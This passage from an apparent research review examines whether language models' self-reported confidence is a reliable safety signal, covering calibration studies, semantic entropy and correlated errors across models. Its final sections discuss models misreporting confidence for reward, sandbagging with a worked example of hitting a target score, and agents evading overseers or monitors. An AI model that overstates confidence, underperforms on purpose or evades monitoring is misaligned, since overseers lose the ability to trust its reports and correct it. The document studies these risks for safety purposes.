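A wrong answer loses 1.4 points at 90% confidence, 3.6 at 99% and 5.9 at 99.9%, while a right answer never gains more than 1. A few extremely confident mistakes can therefore outweigh many good answers, though they barely affect the usual measures. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same expected calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama made more of its mistakes with nearly 100% confidence.

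Wu and colleagues tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier. All of them scored above zero on medical exam questions and below zero on SimpleQA, where none got more than a third of the questions right. A user who followed the models' confidence on SimpleQA would have done worse, on average over all thresholds, than one who ignored the models.

Recalibrating Llama's confidence with a set of known answers raised its score from −2.97 to 0.02, which removed the harm but added almost no benefit. Llama was right 19.4% of the time, and it would also have scored 0.02 by giving every answer 19.4% confidence. The corrected confidence was much more accurate on average, but it was little help in deciding which answers to accept. Wu and colleagues add that how well the correction works depends on how well the known answers reflect real use.

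The most demanding use is to treat high confidence as assurance that a result is safe, for example in place of a review before an irreversible step. This requires both calibration and discrimination in the rare cases where a mistake would do serious harm. Good average results on ordinary tasks don't establish either. By the formula above, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 accepted answers without a mistake, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes at least 2,995. Those answers would have to come from high-stakes cases, and there may never be enough of them.

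### How far to rely on it

The case for using the signal is that it takes little extra compute, comes with every answer and needs no access to the model's internals. In the example above, using it cut the error rate on routine tasks from 5% to 1.3%. The signal may also be improving. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tested whether models could act on their own confidence, without relying on the models' self-reports, and found increasingly strong evidence of this in leading models released since early 2024. GPT-5 also shifted its answers in the right direction when Servajean and Servajean warned it that one kind of mistake was risky.

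The case against using self-reported uncertainty as a safety signal is that it tends to be least reliable where users most need it. Kotte's models averaged 74% to 97% confidence on tasks where their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident on the tasks they got wrong most often. Relying on the signal can also make a system less safe than having no signal, because people who stop checking the results a model is sure of will miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

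Handing a task to a person when the model reports doubt is reasonable in almost any setting, because a false alarm takes only some of that person's time. But it is reasonable to skip a check because the model is confident only if someone has measured how often its confident answers are right on similar tasks.

### Signals that don't rest on the model's word

*Agreement between samples.* One difficulty with comparing a model's repeated answers is that two of them can differ in wording but not in meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $P(C_k)$ is the probability that an answer falls into group $C_k$, the semantic entropy is

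$$-\sum_k P(C_k)\,\ln P(C_k)$$

If a model's ten answers all mean the same thing, their semantic entropy is 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Semantic entropy detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.70 for P(True). The models are now old, but the method needs no labelled examples, so it doesn't depend on new questions resembling a training set. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety gate in medical work.

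Semantic entropy, like other measures of agreement, detects mistakes that change from one attempt to the next but not those that the model always repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two by drawing 15 extra answers to each question and calling an error self-consistent if all of them agreed with the original. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. P(True) doesn't depend on agreement, but it also did worse on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on the others.

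Self-consistent errors may make up a larger share of mistakes as models get larger. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that a second checker in the hard-task example also flags 80% of errors and 20% of correct results, independently of the first. Then 9% of the results that neither checker flags will be wrong, compared with 27% with the first checker alone. But if the second checker catches only 40% of the errors that the first one missed, 22% of the unflagged results will be wrong.

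Tan and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe of a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen's self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.81 on science questions and from 0.85 to 0.93 on trivia.

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing a mistake. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and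 this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after adjusting for accuracy, with only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

The Tan and Kim results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues took all the questions the first model got wrong, including those the second model got right, and measured how often the second model repeated the first one's error. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, which are more common on hard tasks.

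A vote among many models doesn't avoid the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people's. Some correlation is unavoidable, since everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens. Kaddour and colleagues also found that coding agents usually agreed on forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

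*A record of past outcomes.* The threshold example depends on knowing the error rate, which a record of similar tasks supplies. The absence of a flag will not reassure a user who knows that a model fails 60% of the time. The user should apply the record directly instead of leaving that to the model, because the models in the contract experiment stayed overconfident even with their past failures in the prompt. Like a tuned threshold, though, a record is of little use for a new model or a new kind of task.

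The result of a computer-checked proof, a software test or a laboratory experiment doesn't depend on how confident the model is or how persuasive its argument sounds. These checks are the strongest signals where they exist, but each covers only what someone has specified. A proof checker can accept a valid proof of a badly stated theorem, and two of the model's answers in the conjecture study exploited faulty statements. Software tests can miss cases that nobody thought of. Some checks are also slow or expensive, and confidence can then help decide which results to check first. This requires only discrimination, meaning that the model tends to be more confident in correct results than in wrong ones.

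### When a model has a reason to misreport

In every failure so far, the model reported its estimate honestly, but the estimate was wrong. A model could also report a number that differs from its estimate. For example, if training rewarded a model for having its work accepted, it could earn more reward by overstating its confidence.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary mistakes from answers in which a model "lies" for reward, and their method, semantic entropy, isn't designed to detect the latter. A model that gave the same false answer every time would have a semantic entropy of zero. Checks of the work itself, such as a formal proof, don't have this weakness.

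Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence a model reports may differ from the "true confidence" that guides its decisions. In their contract experiment, the models' decisions closely matched their reports, which suggests that the two kinds of confidence were similar. But the models had no incentive to misstate their confidence, so the result doesn't show whether their reports would still match their decisions if they had one.

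A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its true ability on a test, for instance to appear less dangerous. To reach a chosen score, it has to predict which questions it can answer. Suppose it can answer 60% of them but predicts that it can answer 90%, and it aims for a score of 50%. It will try to answer about 56% of the questions and fail the rest on purpose, so it will score about 33%. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

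### Is poor self-prediction a safeguard?

Overconfidence makes agents less reliable, because they take on tasks they will fail and carry on when they should stop. Barkan and colleagues point out that it can also limit the harm an agent does. One failed step can expose a cyberattack, or an AI system's attempt to evade its overseers or acquire resources without permission. An overconfident agent is more likely to act too early and get caught than one that can predict its failures and wait for a good opportunity.

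This protection works only if people notice failures and respond to them. An overconfident agent also makes more attempts, and some may succeed. If an attack has a 10% chance of working, a cautious agent might never try it. But if 20 overconfident agents each try it once, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody stops the later ones.

The evidence on harmful plans is indirect as well. Barkan and colleagues tested models on ordinary coding tasks, not on attacks or attempts to evade oversight. They suggest measuring self-prediction in tests where models try to get past a monitor. Some models in the contract experiment became more cautious after failures, and an agent might avoid detection just by doing the same.

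They also warn that calibration could improve quickly in future models. Developers have good reasons to improve it, since a model that can predict when it will fail is more useful and easier to supervise. But the same training would make it better at predicting when a harmful action would succeed.
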